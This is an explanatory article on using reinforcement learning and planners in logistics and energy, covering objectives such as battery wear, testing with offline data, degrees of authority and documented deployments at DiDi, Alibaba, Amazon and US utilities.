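# Reinforcement learning and planning systems in logistics and energy: choosing objectives, testing and safe operation

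## How learned controllers and planners make operating decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a decision rule by scoring the results of its actions over time. A planner is a program that uses a model of a system to compare sequences of future actions before choosing one. Companies use both to order stock, dispatch vehicles, cool large buildings and schedule energy equipment. Power-network operators are studying the same methods.

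In all these jobs the same kind of decision is made repeatedly, and each choice changes the circumstances of the next. If a battery's charge is sold at noon, none is left to sell at six, and a driver sent to the airport cannot pick up a passenger in the centre. The immediate result of a choice is therefore a poor guide to its value, so these methods score a whole run of choices. A rule, an optimiser or a team of people is nearly always doing the job already. This incumbent controller is the standard against which a new one is judged, and its past decisions are often the main source of training data.

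### State, action, policy, reward and return

As an example, a full 1 MWh battery can buy or sell electricity at 50 euros per MWh in the first hour, 20 in the second and 90 in the third, and charging wastes no energy. The state is the information the controller uses to decide: the hour, the prices, and whether the battery is full or empty. The action is what the controller does in that hour: sell, buy or hold. A policy is the rule that maps what the controller observes to an action. The reward is the number the controller has to maximise, here the euros received in the hour, counted as negative when the battery buys.

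The return is the sum of the rewards over time. Selling, recharging and selling again gives 50 − 20 + 90 = 120 euros. Waiting until the last hour to sell gives 0 + 0 + 90 = 90 euros. Real problems have the same parts, but their states and actions are larger. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a cooling-plant controller with a state of 50 measurements, an action of 12 settings and a reward equal to minus the energy used in five minutes.

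Many operations have no last hour, and for these the usual definition shrinks later rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from time t as

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A value below 1 keeps an endless sum finite. It also decides how far ahead the policy looks. With γ = 0 the battery sells at 50 and then never recharges, because buying costs 20 euros now and the 90 comes later; it ends the day with 50. As a rough guide, Murphy equates a discount factor of 1 − 1/T with a horizon of about T steps. At five-minute steps, then, γ = 0.99 reaches a little over eight hours ahead, which may be too short for a building that stores heat overnight. Since prices, weather and demand are uncertain, training aims at the highest return on average.

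Control engineers use other words for the same setup. They call the program that acts the "controller" and the thing it acts on the "plant", and they minimise a cost where reinforcement learning maximises a reward.

### Fixed rules, planners and learned policies

The simplest policy is a fixed rule, such as "sell above 45 euros, buy below 25", which earns the full 120 on the day above. But if the third price is 22, following the rule means buying at 20 and ending with unsold energy. That earns 30, while selling once and stopping would have earned 50. Most large cooling plants run on fixed rules, and Luo and colleagues point out that it is hard to write one that stays efficient across all weather, loads and equipment conditions.

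A planner works out a new answer each time, using a model. For the battery, the model is a price forecast and some arithmetic about the charge level. Each hour allows two actions (sell or hold when full, buy or hold when empty), so a three-hour day has eight plans, and a program can list them all and choose the best. Listing every plan quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. A week of quarter-hours has 672 decisions, so planners at that scale rely on numerical optimisation.

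Model predictive control is the form of planning most common in engineering. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle. Starting from the current state, the controller uses its model to predict the results of each sequence of actions over a limited horizon, and finds the sequence with the lowest total cost that respects the stated limits. It carries out only the first action, then measures the new state and solves the problem again. Suppose the battery sells at 50 under a plan that has it recharge later, and the forecast price for the third hour then drops from 90 to 15. The next plan leaves out the purchase.

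A planner looks ahead only to a finite horizon, so it needs a value for whatever is left at that point. A planner that looks one hour ahead and puts no value on stored energy behaves like the policy with γ = 0 and earns 50. Reiter and colleagues note that a good estimate of this terminal value allows a shorter horizon, while a longer horizon takes more computing at every step. A planner can also include limits such as "never exceed this temperature" directly in its problem, though the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Sometimes no plan satisfies every limit and the solver returns no plan, so engineers often replace a strict limit with a heavy penalty for breaking it.

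Reinforcement learning gets its policy from scored experience. One large family of methods estimates an action value, written Q(s, a): the return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. The method known as Q-learning starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects them after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state that followed, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the battery goes through the same three prices many times, with γ = 1. At first, the estimate for buying in the second hour is a loss of 20. Once the learner has found that a full battery earns 90 in the third hour, the estimate for buying rises to −20 + 90 = 70. The estimate for selling in the first hour then rises to 50 + 70 = 120, compared with 90 for holding. The policy takes the action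 with the higher value, so it sells. The learner had no forecast, but it had to try each action, including the bad ones, often enough to learn its value. Another family of methods uses no table of values and adjusts the policy directly towards actions that led to high returns.

The choice between planning and learning depends largely on whether a good model exists. Li (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Applications*, uses route-finding as an example. Always going to the nearest next stop can miss the shortest route. Reinforcement learning can find that route by exploring the network and scoring the results, but anyone who has the map can find it efficiently with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route-finding method. A planner does most of its computing when a decision is needed, while a learned policy needs long training and then produces decisions almost at once. If the operator changes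 the objective or a limit, a planner can include the change in its next calculation, but Reiter and colleagues warn that a learned policy may need a whole new set of training data. They note that their comparison is simplified and has exceptions.

### Deployed systems mix the methods

Researchers have long combined planning and learning. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers systems that learn a model from data and then plan with it. A planner can also use a learned estimate for its terminal value, so that a short plan accounts for distant consequences.

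Commercial systems tend to combine learned and conventional methods because the company already has an optimiser that works. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reviews deployments in several industries and finds the learned part confined to a narrow component of an existing system. At the ride-hailing company DiDi, a conventional matching method assigns drivers to orders every two seconds, using weights that include reinforcement learning's estimates of long-run value. In Alibaba's inventory ordering, a neural network sets a target stock level, and a fixed formula subtracts the stock already on hand or on its way. Either system can correctly be called "a reinforcement learning controller", but the term gives little indication of which part made a given decision. Because the parts work together, a reported gain usually belongs to the combination.

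### Simulators, stored records and live operation

A learner can get experience from three sources, of which a simulator provides the most. It runs faster than the real operation, many copies can run at once, and a bad action in it harms nobody. However, a simulator differs from the real system, a difference that *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the reality gap, and a policy can fit the peculiarities of the simulator it trained on. One common countermeasure is to train on many varied versions of the simulator, in the hope that the real system falls within their range.

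Stored records are the natural alternative when an existing controller has run for years. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines offline learning as training on a fixed dataset collected by another policy, without interacting with the system. In online learning, the policy gathers new experience as it improves. The word "online" misleads many newcomers because, as Rawat observes, online training nearly always takes place inside a simulator.

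Records show only what followed the actions the incumbent took, not what the alternatives would have brought. If the incumbent always held the battery's charge until the evening, its logs contain no morning sales, and a learner has to estimate the result of one without examples. A neural network will still produce an estimate for such an action, and it can be far too high. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will then choose the actions with the least data behind them.

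Learning on the live system removes both gaps, but mistakes then affect real operations. Some companies do it. Rawat describes a hotel pricing system that updated its estimates from actual revenue after each completed episode. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes a more cautious approach, in which operators train a first policy on the incumbent's logs, run it, train the next policy on the data it produces, and repeat. Many applied projects use all three sources in turn, starting with records, refining the policy in a simulator, and then running it live with its parameters frozen.

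### The battery again, with wear

So far the battery's reward has been trading revenue, but batteries also wear out with use. Suppose each discharge reduces the battery's value by 40 euros.

| Plan | Trading revenue | Wear | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell, recharge, sell again | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| Wait and sell in the last hour | 90 | 40 | 50 |

A planner that ignores wear picks the first plan, which is worse, even though the planner's forecast and arithmetic are correct. A learner with the same reward would choose the same plan, and more training would only make it do so more consistently.

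The operational goal is what the operator wants from the system, including things nobody has measured. For the battery's owner, it is profit over the battery's whole life. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of the operational goal, here the day's trading revenue. The proxy does no harm as long as it ranks the plans in the same order as the operational goal. If wear were 20 euros per discharge, the plans would be worth 80 and 70 euros, and the revenue-only planner would choose the better one. Above 30 euros the order reverses, because the extra cycle earns only 50 − 20 = 30 euros before wear. *Factoring the Cycle Aging Cost of Batteries Participating in Electricity Markets* (2017) makes the general point that trading profit depends on the wear from each cycle as well as the gap between prices, and that this wear should be counted as an operating cost.

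Larger studies find the same pattern. *Impact of Battery Degradation on Market Participation of Utility-Scale Batteries* (2020) scheduled one large battery with and without a wear cost. When wear had no cost, the schedule used all the battery's available capacity and included deep cycles. Adding the cost reduced energy purchases to only 12 MWh, because energy trading alone did not earn enough to cover the damage. In *Unlocking Extra Value from Grid Batteries Using Advanced Models* (2020), a planner with a physics-based model of ageing limited degradation to 1.7% over a year of operation, 90% less than with a planner that did not account for ageing.

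A battery planner can account for wear by subtracting its cost from trading revenue. *Depreciation Cost is a Poor Proxy for Revenue Lost to Aging* (Kumtepeli, Hesse and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach in simulation. The planner had an exact model of how the battery aged, and it replanned daily over a seven-day window until the battery had lost 20% of its capacity. The usual method prices wear by spreading the purchase cost over the capacity the battery can lose before retirement, so a 1,000-dollar battery that retires at a 20% loss has a wear price of 50 dollars per percentage point. Yet lifetime revenue peaked when the wear price was about six times the usual one, or about three times with a 5% interest rate. Each lost point of capacity reduces future trading revenue, and that revenue can be worth much more than a share of the purchase price. A mismatch between the wear price and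 the lost revenue could cut profit by 30–50% compared with the best case. Revenue minus the wear cost was still a better proxy than revenue alone.

A controller can also give too much weight to evening out battery ageing. *Degradation-Aware Model Predictive Control for Battery Swapping Stations under Energy Arbitrage* (2025) compares several strategies, including one that chose batteries only to even out their ageing. That strategy produced the most uniform wear, but it kept buying energy without earning revenue, and its aggressive charging made the batteries age faster.

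### Distribution shift and the shortage of trials

Kumtepeli and colleagues also tried a wear price that adjusts automatically based on the previous year's revenue per unit of wear. It came within a fraction of a percent of the best fixed price, but they caution that the method works only if recent revenue is representative of future revenue.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that a system's training or testing covered and those it meets in use. Some of it comes from outside. For example, if evening prices fall to 30 euros, a battery policy that learned to wait for the evening earns 30 where an early sale would have earned 50. Equipment also changes as pumps lose efficiency and pipes clog, often with no sensor to record it. The new policy itself causes some of the shift, because it acts differently from the one it replaced and brings the operation into states that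 rarely appear in the earlier records. Levine and colleagues treat this as one of the central difficulties of offline learning. A learned policy may still work outside its training conditions, but its behaviour there is hard to predict. Planners have a similar problem when their models stop matching the system.

More trials would help with much of this, and a game can supply them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, trained on millions of games against itself. A warehouse network or a chiller plant usually exists in only one copy and runs in real time. A battery that follows a daily price cycle completes 365 trials in a year, all under that year's weather and market conditions. The cooling plant produces around 10,000 five-minute examples a month. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention systems with control steps ranging from an hour to several months, where the result of a decision may take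 months to appear.

Trials can also do harm, because an experimental stock order ties up money or leaves a customer without goods, and a bad setting can damage equipment. The policy therefore has to perform acceptably while it is still learning. Operators keep exploration narrow for this reason, so their records cover few states and very few accidents. The first policy often has to be good enough using only those records, since Dulac-Arnold and colleagues find that system owners often decide whether to grant access based on how it performs.

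## Choosing which decision to hand over: where these systems run today

An operator that adopts one of these methods has to choose which decision to hand over and how much authority to give the system. A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand can appear on a planner's screen, feed into a scheduling program, or trigger a purchase that nobody reviews. A planner may notice and correct a forecast that is 5% too low, but if the purchase is automatic, the company pays for the error.

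### Four degrees of authority

In the most limited arrangement, the system advises a person, who can ignore the advice. Two US power companies, NextEra Energy and Santee Cooper, describe their AI tools as support for their staff.

A system with more authority supplies a number to an optimiser that the company already runs. DiDi's driver matching works like this, and so did a 2015 pilot at China Lodging Group, a budget hotel chain, which Rawat describes. A hotel has to decide how many rooms to release at each of several rates as the date of the stay approaches. The learner chose only an average discount of 10, 20 or 30%. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, then divided the remaining rooms among five customer segments so that the average discount stayed within that figure. The chain wanted this division of work because hotel managers would not act on an allocation they could not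 explain, and they already thought in terms of discounts. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8% relative to a weighted mix of comparable hotels, though only five hotels took part.

A system can also send setpoints (target values, such as a water temperature) to a lower-level controller that holds them. Learned control of cooling plants works this way. The lower-level controller keeps the plant steady even when the targets are poor, but it doesn't correct a target that wastes energy.

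Finally, the system can output the decision itself. Alibaba's ordering policy produces the quantity to buy. On part of YouTube's traffic, a learned controller picks the compression setting for each frame of a video.

Some companies use reinforcement learning without giving it authority over live operations. According to Rawat, Meta trains on logged auctions to find better parameters for an existing bidding rule, then deploys only those parameters, not the neural networks. Engineers can inspect the few parameters before release, and they already know the rule that uses them. A cautious operator whose existing rule works reasonably well could start the same way.

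A system's formal role can differ from its role in practice. DiDi's matcher runs every two seconds, so no dispatcher can review its output, even though the learned part only supplies weights. An advisory system has in practice taken over the decision if control-room staff accept every recommendation. An operator can check for this by recording how often staff reject the advice and whether they were right to.

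Language-model agents fit the same scale. An agent that drafts a purchase order for a buyer to approve is giving advice, and one with permission to send the order is making the final decision. Their authority is easier to extend, though, because a company can move an agent from drafting to sending by changing a permission, without retraining or retesting anything. The agents that power companies describe give advice. Santee Cooper's agent builds financial scenarios, and the company's supplier, Google Cloud (2026), expects this work to take hours or days instead of the weeks or months it took a small team. Smith (2026) reports in *Resilient, Reliable, Ready* that the French energy company Engie has developed agents that analyse engineering and operational information for its teams.

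### What counts as a confirmed deployment

Many papers with "real-world" in the title report results from a simulator or from old records. Rawat therefore asks for documentation on four points before accepting a case as a production deployment:

- what the learner controlled
- how it reached production
- which guardrails and fallbacks surrounded it
- how the company measured its effect

DiDi's dispatch meets this standard. A well-known study of share trading does not, because nobody traded live with the resulting policy, although the study used a year and a half of NASDAQ order records accurate to the millisecond. A paper on advertising bids also falls short because it claims industrial use but reports results on stored datasets. Rawat accepts the cooling of two commercial buildings as a field trial, but does not count Google's data-centre cooling as reinforcement learning without a public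 primary source that confirms the method.

These criteria assess published documentation, so a company that runs an excellent system but publishes nothing will fail them. The confirmed list is therefore a lower bound and favours companies that publish more. Nearly all the cases come from a few very large technology platforms, and the hotel chain is the only operator from outside the technology industry. Documentation is also weaker evidence than an independent check. The account of Alibaba's system is a preprint from the deployment itself, with some details withheld for confidentiality, and Rawat advises against treating its figures as audited.

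In the live systems covered here, the learned part nearly always controls a narrow piece of an operation that already worked, and it typically improves the result by one or two per cent. Simulations and replays of old data show gains from tens of per cent to more than a hundred. Part of that gap must come from the comparison, since a live test compares the new system with an existing one that people have tuned for years.

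The survey excludes robotics, and its only energy case is building cooling. Warehouse robots and power companies are therefore a useful check on whether the narrow pattern holds more widely.

### Amazon's warehouse robots

Amazon has deployed more than a million robots across over 300 facilities. Some carry shelves of stock to workstations, and others carry parcels to the right chute. In mid-2025 the company announced DeepFleet, an AI model that it compared to a traffic management system for a congested city. Amazon said the model would improve the robots' travel time by 10%.

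The technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), describes a more limited project, in which Amazon's researchers trained four kinds of neural network to forecast robot movements from records of what the robots had done. The most accurate one overall predicts each robot's next action from its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. The researchers trained it on about five million robot-hours of data. They tested all four models by having each predict the next 60 seconds, using seven days of records from seven warehouse floors that they had kept out of training.

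One of their measures was congestion, the share of travel time that robots lose to one another:

congestion delay = (actual travel time − travel time with no interference) / actual travel time

If a trip takes 100 seconds and would have taken 80 on an empty floor, delay makes up 20% of the trip time. The best model's forecasts of this share were off by 3.4% in relative terms, so it would predict roughly 19.3% or 20.7% instead of 20%, but its forecast paths were about 8.7 metres from the true ones on average. A smaller model, with 13 million parameters against the best model's 97 million, had an error of 14% on the delay share. A model that treated the floor as an image, with each robot as one pixel, had an error of 187%.

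These forecasts are good, but they don't choose what the robots do. The models learned to predict what the fleet did under Amazon's existing coordination software, so a perfect prediction would reproduce that software's traffic jams. Shortening trips requires comparing alternatives and choosing a better one. A planner could do this with the forecasts as its model, or engineers could train the network further with reinforcement learning. *DeepFleet* lists congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and rescheduling as intended applications, and describes use in "applications beyond simulation" as an eventual hope. Better routes would also create traffic patterns that are rare in the training records, which is the distribution shift that any new policy causes.

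It is unclear whether the 10% figure is a forecast or a measured result. *Amazon marks deployment of 1 millionth robot* (Francis, 2025) reported it as an expected improvement, but AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes DeepFleet in the present tense as coordinating thousands of robots to cut travel time by 10%. Amazon's announcement does not give the baseline, the number of sites or the method of comparison. A 10% cut in travel time is also smaller than a 10% gain in output. If robots spend half of each job travelling and the rest loading and waiting, the cut shortens the job by 5%. By Rawat's criteria, this is a company's claim of deployment, supported by a published forecasting model but no published measurement of the effect.

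Other research on robot routing looks more like DiDi's design. The strongest methods for finding paths for many robots at once have mostly been search algorithms with hand-written rules of thumb. *DeepFleet* recounts that since 2024 several groups have kept the search but replaced those rules with learned predictions, and that the combination runs faster and finds better routes.

### Dispatch, storage and power plants

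Utility dispatch means continually deciding how much each power station produces and when to buy or sell. The two best-publicised AI cases of 2026 appear to use methods other than reinforcement learning, although it seems well suited to the task. Reports about AI in utilities often leave the method vague.

NextEra Energy launched a suite called Optos in 2026. One of its products, Optos Composer, coordinates fuel, generation, trading, operating reserves and storage in one system. Smith, who works for the Google division that supplied the underlying platform, describes it as system-wide optimisation that helps operating teams make market decisions. That description fits a planner, but it gives no grounds for calling the product reinforcement learning, because an optimiser of this kind need not learn at all. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*,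 puts the savings from dispatch optimisation at 20 million dollars. This figure is the company's own and depends on an estimate of what dispatch would have cost without the software.

Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, is deploying Google's WeatherNext 2 to help predict electricity demand. The model produces hundreds of possible weather scenarios in under a minute, up to 15 days ahead. If the utility overestimates demand, it spends money on fuel and operations it does not need, and if it underestimates demand, it has to buy power on the spot market, often at high prices. Tami Wilson, the chief financial officer, told Google Cloud that on the coldest winter day, a one-degree difference in temperature can cost up to $100,000 an hour. The model forecasts the weather, and the utility's staff and existing tools still decide what to generate or buy.

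Larson lists that hourly figure among the savings from AI, but it is the cost of a forecasting error on the worst day, and the utility has not yet reported a measured saving. DiGangi (2026), in *Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting*, describes the tools as planned, and Smith gives the target as up to 3 million dollars a year. At the worst-day rate, 30 hours with a one-degree error would cost that much. The benefit may therefore come from a few days each winter, and results from a mild winter would be weak evidence of whether the forecasts had paid for themselves.

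Software has more authority in battery trading, because bids are due at least hourly. NextEra Energy Resources' *Optimize Battery Returns* describes a local electricity supplier in California that chose the company's software over hiring traders and building its own system. The software automates bids using what the company calls algorithmic trading strategies. The connection to the supplier's market agent was still unfinished, so the case study describes a design and includes no trading results.

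Gas turbines and boilers already have fast automatic controllers for fuel and air, and separate protection systems that shut the machine down. A learned system would sit above these and suggest setpoints, much as in a cooling plant. In *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), Mark Robens of Siemens Energy argues that AI in power plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected operational data. The plant's sensors provide efficiency and emissions data within minutes, which suits learning. But damage from heat and stress builds up over years, so, as with battery wear, a policy that optimizes for efficiency could wear out an expensive machine before any measurement showed the damage.

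Research on power systems also leans towards buildings. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that work on real equipment is rare and mostly concerns low-risk settings such as building energy management, while studies of the grid rely on simulation. A mistake in a building usually just makes a room uncomfortable. On the grid, an operator can easily restrict the commands a policy may send, but it is much harder to guarantee that voltages and power flows stay within limits afterwards, because the grid responds to commands in complicated ways.

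### The deployment record

The table goes from systems that give advice to systems that make final decisions. The last two rows are company descriptions of software whose exact authority is unclear or not yet in effect.

| Operator | Decision | Where the output goes | Method | Date and scale | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santee Cooper | How much power to plan for | Planning staff | Learned weather forecasts, no reinforcement learning described | Announced September 2026; supplies 2 million people | Expected savings only (Google Cloud) |
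| NextEra Energy | Generation, fuel, storage and trading | Operating teams | System-wide optimisation | Launched 2026; savings of $20 million | Company figure (Larson) |
| DiDi | Which driver gets which order | Existing matching optimiser | Reinforcement learning estimates long-run value | Published 2022; tens of millions of orders a day | Live test in five cities (Rawat) |
| Two commercial buildings, with Trane Technologies | Cooling-plant settings | Existing plant controllers | Reinforcement learning from records | Published 2022; about three months per site | Live field trial (Rawat) |
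| Alibaba | How much stock to order | Final order quantity | Reinforcement learning with an inventory formula | October 2025; over 1 million product–warehouse pairs | Company comparisons with the incumbent (Rawat) |
| Amazon | How warehouse robots move | Fleet coordination | Neural network that forecasts movement | Announced July 2025; fleet of 1 million robots | Company claim, plus forecasting tests (Amazon; *DeepFleet*) |
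| A California electricity supplier | When a battery charges and sells | Market bids, through an agent | Algorithmic trading | Undated; one battery system | Company case study before completion (NextEra Energy Resources) |

Rawat's finding holds up in this comparison, but "narrow" needs a closer definition. Alibaba's policy, which Rawat calls the clearest public case of a learned policy running an entire replenishment operation, sets only one quantity, but it does so for every product on the platform. A systematic error would therefore affect a million stock positions at once. The inventory formula around the policy is a weak restraint, since the network could in principle learn to cancel it out. An operator considering a policy that controls only one number should also check how many products that number is set for.

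NextEra's software covers many kinds of decision together, but people act on its output. The published description is of optimisation, which can account for a new fuel contract or a maintenance outage the next time it runs. Amazon's announcement describes a learned model directing a whole fleet. This could be a counterexample, but the company has not published which decisions the model makes and which the existing coordination software makes.

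The finding may also partly reflect how the cases were selected. A company can switch a single component on and off and measure the difference within weeks, but it can hardly do that with an entire supply chain. Rawat includes only cases with a measured effect, so broad systems are less likely to qualify even if they exist. The finding is best read as showing that narrow handovers are the ones with evidence behind them.

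### Questions that decide whether to hand a decision over

If a decision does not change the situation in which the next one is made, the operator needs only a good prediction and a rule for acting on it, and reinforcement learning adds unnecessary complexity. Facebook's Horizon platform, which Rawat uses as a template for production systems, checks logged data for this dependence before anyone trains a policy. It fits a model that predicts the next state and the reward. If no information about the current state helps predict the next one, the decisions do not form a sequence. If nothing in the state both responds to the action and helps predict the reward, the operator can estimate the immediate result of each action and take the best.

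How often a decision repeats also matters, because frequent decisions supply training data and make small gains easier to detect. A common rule of thumb for comparing two averages calls for about 16·(s/d)² observations of each system, where s is the usual variation and d is the difference to detect. If an operation's daily cost varies by about 10% and the new system saves 1%, the operator needs 1,600 days with each system, or nearly nine years in total at one site. A thousand similar and independent sites could collect the same 3,200 days of data in just over three days. This largely explains why the one-per-cent gains come from giant platforms. A single factory or power station needs either a larger expected gain or much less variable measurements.

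Reversibility matters more than the size of a typical error. A robot that takes a poor route loses a few seconds, and the next trip is unaffected. Unnecessary stock can take months to sell. Rawat rules out live exploration where one irreversible mistake could be catastrophic and no guardrail would catch it. Small errors also matter when they come quickly. An undertrained bidding agent can lose millions within hours. A useful estimate multiplies the cost of a bad decision by the number of decisions the system makes before someone can notice and stop it. At one decision every two seconds, an error of one euro each time adds up to 1,800 euros in an hour.

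An operator also needs to know what its records contain. At a minimum, they need to cover the situation, the action and the outcome. Ideally, production systems also store which other actions were available and the probability with which the old system chose its action, because analysts need those probabilities to estimate how a different policy would have performed. Power companies may be further from meeting these requirements. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, that most of them would be unable to trace afterwards what information an AI system had used, what action it took and why.

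A good existing method supplies training data and a fallback, but it leaves less to gain. On standard inventory problems, researchers have found that deep reinforcement learning matches strong rules only after extensive tuning and often loses to specialised ones. Rawat simulated a shop and its supplier, each placing orders for 500 periods, to measure the cost of learning on the job. Over the whole run, a simple local rule cost 1,965 units more than the best possible policy, while a system that learned a model of the supply chain and planned with it cost 3,879 more. By the end, the learning system cost 8.00 units per period, compared with 9.84 for the rule and 6.61 for the best possible policy. If its lead over the rule stayed constant, it would need about another 1,040 periods to recover its extra early costs, which is close to three years of daily orders. Learning from records or in a simulator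 first can avoid much of this cost.

In delivery routing, the existing optimiser may be good enough, since with a good map and reliable travel times it can recompute the routes whenever an order changes. Learning may still help estimate what the map leaves out, such as how long a driver will need to find parking, and the optimiser can use those estimates.

Before building anything, an operator can measure how much room its current system leaves for improvement. It can replay past months with full knowledge of what happened, compute the best decisions in hindsight, and compare their cost with what it actually paid. No real system will get costs that low, so if the gap is only 1%, the project should stop. Rawat also recommends choosing the evaluation method before development starts and spending most of the effort on logging, guardrails, monitoring and retraining.

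### A shelf and a cold morning

In a robot warehouse, after a worker takes an item from a shelf, a robot has to put the shelf somewhere, and the choice of space affects later choices. The usual instinct is to use the nearest free space. Suppose this saves 20 seconds for a shelf of slow-selling goods. If a popular shelf comes next, has to go 20 seconds further out each way, and makes six round trips that day, the warehouse loses 240 seconds on those trips.

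Choosing where to put each shelf is a good decision to hand over. It repeats all day on every floor, a robot can move a badly placed shelf at the next opportunity, and the fleet's software already records positions, goals and travel times. The nearest-space rule is a ready fallback. The record of existing systems suggests a design in which the learner would estimate the long-run value of putting a given shelf in a given space. The existing coordinator would use that estimate to assign spaces, and would still check that the space is free and the route is open.

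Reinforcement learning is a poor choice for a utility deciding, two days before an extreme cold spell, how much power to secure in advance, even though the far larger sums involved make it tempting. The purchase has no influence on the weather and very little on demand, so most of the uncertainty is a forecasting problem. Slow-starting power stations and stored energy do link one hour to the next, but engineers can write down the rules for these links and give them to a planner. Extreme cold comes a few times in a winter at most, so the records hold few examples. If the utility buys too little, it must pay the spot price, however high, and an experiment could cost 100,000 dollars an hour for each degree of error. Santee Cooper's approach, which uses learning only for the weather forecast and leaves people in charge of the purchase, suits the decision much better.

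Before training can begin on the shelf decision, the designers still have to choose how to score it. Customers want their orders on time. Travel time is easy to record and an obvious score, but a fleet can cut its average travel time while a few urgent orders wait.

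## Writing the objective: how a measured target departs from the operational goal

A retailer wants its products in stock when customers look for them, without tying up more money in inventory than necessary. Training an ordering policy requires expressing that goal as a number. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Alibaba employees, describes in unusual detail how the company did this for Tmall, its online store for consumers.

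### Two metrics in place of profit

Textbooks on inventory usually score each day as

loss = b × unmet demand + h × unsold stock

where b is the cost of a missed sale and h the cost of holding a unit overnight. Alibaba does not evaluate its policies this way, partly because b and h are hard to put a figure on and partly because nobody can observe unmet demand. When a product runs out at noon, the customers who would have bought it that afternoon leave no sales record. *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control* (2026) states the problem formally: the retailer sees only the smaller of demand and stock, plus a yes-or-no signal of whether the stock was enough. If it was not, a day with 11 sales could have had demand for 12 units or for 500.

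Alibaba uses two metrics that it can calculate from its own records. With I(t) for the stock at the start of day t, d(t) for that day's demand and N for the number of days, they are

stockout rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[d(t) ≥ I(t)]

turnover time = Σ max(I(t) − d(t), 0) / Σ min(I(t), d(t))

The bracket in the first formula equals 1 on a day that ends with no stock left and 0 otherwise, so the result is the share of days ending in a stockout. The second formula divides the stock left each evening by the units sold, which gives roughly the number of days a unit stays in stock before it is sold.

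Training minimises a weighted combination of stockout rate and turnover time. In Xie and colleagues' tests, cutting the stockout rate by one percentage point counted about as much as cutting turnover time by two days. A policy that cuts turnover time by three days but raises the stockout rate by one point therefore counts as an improvement.

Reinforcement learning also needs a score for each order, but turnover time is the ratio of average stock to daily sales over the whole period. Alibaba approximates it by calculating the ratio between one delivery and the next. This changes the objective slightly, because it gives extra weight to stretches when sales are slow. Suppose average stock is 100 units in each of two equally long stretches, with sales of 10 units a day in the first and 90 in the second. The two ratios are 10 days and 1.1 days, which average 5.6 days, but turnover time for the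 whole period is 2 days.

Training also requires an estimate of unmet demand, because the simulator replays past days with different orders and needs a figure for what customers would have bought if there had been more stock. Alibaba extrapolates from the time of day when the product ran out. In the simplest version, 30 sales by noon imply demand for 60, which is too low for a product that people mostly buy in the evening. When only 11 units were on the shelf, random variation alone causes an error of about 30% in the estimate. Xie and colleagues take the success of the deployed policy as a sign that the method works, but this is indirect evidence, since neither metric measures missed sales.

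### From the network's output to an order

Each order at Alibaba takes four steps:

1. The network receives the product's current stock, the shipments on their way, and 190 other features, such as its category, supplier, delivery time and upcoming promotions.
2. It outputs five coefficients. Four of them multiply recent sales, longer-term sales, a short-term forecast and a longer-term forecast, and the fifth is a constant. The sum is the target stock level.
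3. A fixed formula subtracts all the stock on hand or on its way.
4. If the result is negative, the order is zero.

This is a base-stock policy, a standard form in inventory theory. If the target is 120 units and there are 30 in the warehouse and 50 on their way, the order is 40. If customers buy 35 units before the next review, the next order is 35 if the target stays the same, or 115 if a promotion has raised it to 200.

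The form leaves the objective unchanged but makes a good policy easier to find, because it discourages mistakes such as placing a large order for a full warehouse. On Alibaba's stored data, the same learning method without these formulas had a stockout rate 10.1 points higher and a turnover time 6.1 days longer. Each version had only ten rounds of tuning, which took about a day each, so more tuning might have narrowed the gap.

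### Pilot, rollout and upkeep

Alibaba made three comparisons as it put the policy into service.

| Period | Products | Compared with | Stockout rate | Turnover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of imported products | The other 90%, before and after | Down 0.83 points | Down 9.53 days |
| April 2025 | All imported products | Simulation of the old policy | No clear difference | Down 1 day |
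| April 2025 | 87% of domestic products | Simulation of the old policy | No clear difference | Down 2 days |
| July–August 2025 | Imported products | The same months of 2024 | Not noticeably worse | Down 20% |

The 2024 pilot used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in the other products from the change in the piloted ones. This removes anything that affected all of them equally. But Alibaba had picked problem products with plenty of room for improvement. Some of them were probably doing badly only temporarily, so part of the 9.5-day improvement would have happened without a new policy.

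The April comparison covers nearly the whole range and is a better guide to the size of the effect. However, it compares real results with a simulation of the old policy. The simulation used the actual delivery delays, but any error in it carries over into the reported gain. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the summer comparison does not separate the policy's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in a year.

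Gains were largest for the fastest-selling domestic products, at 4.04 days, and smallest for the slowest-selling, at 0.64 days. Assuming an average inventory of 5 billion yuan, Alibaba estimates that it holds 350 million yuan less stock and saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs.

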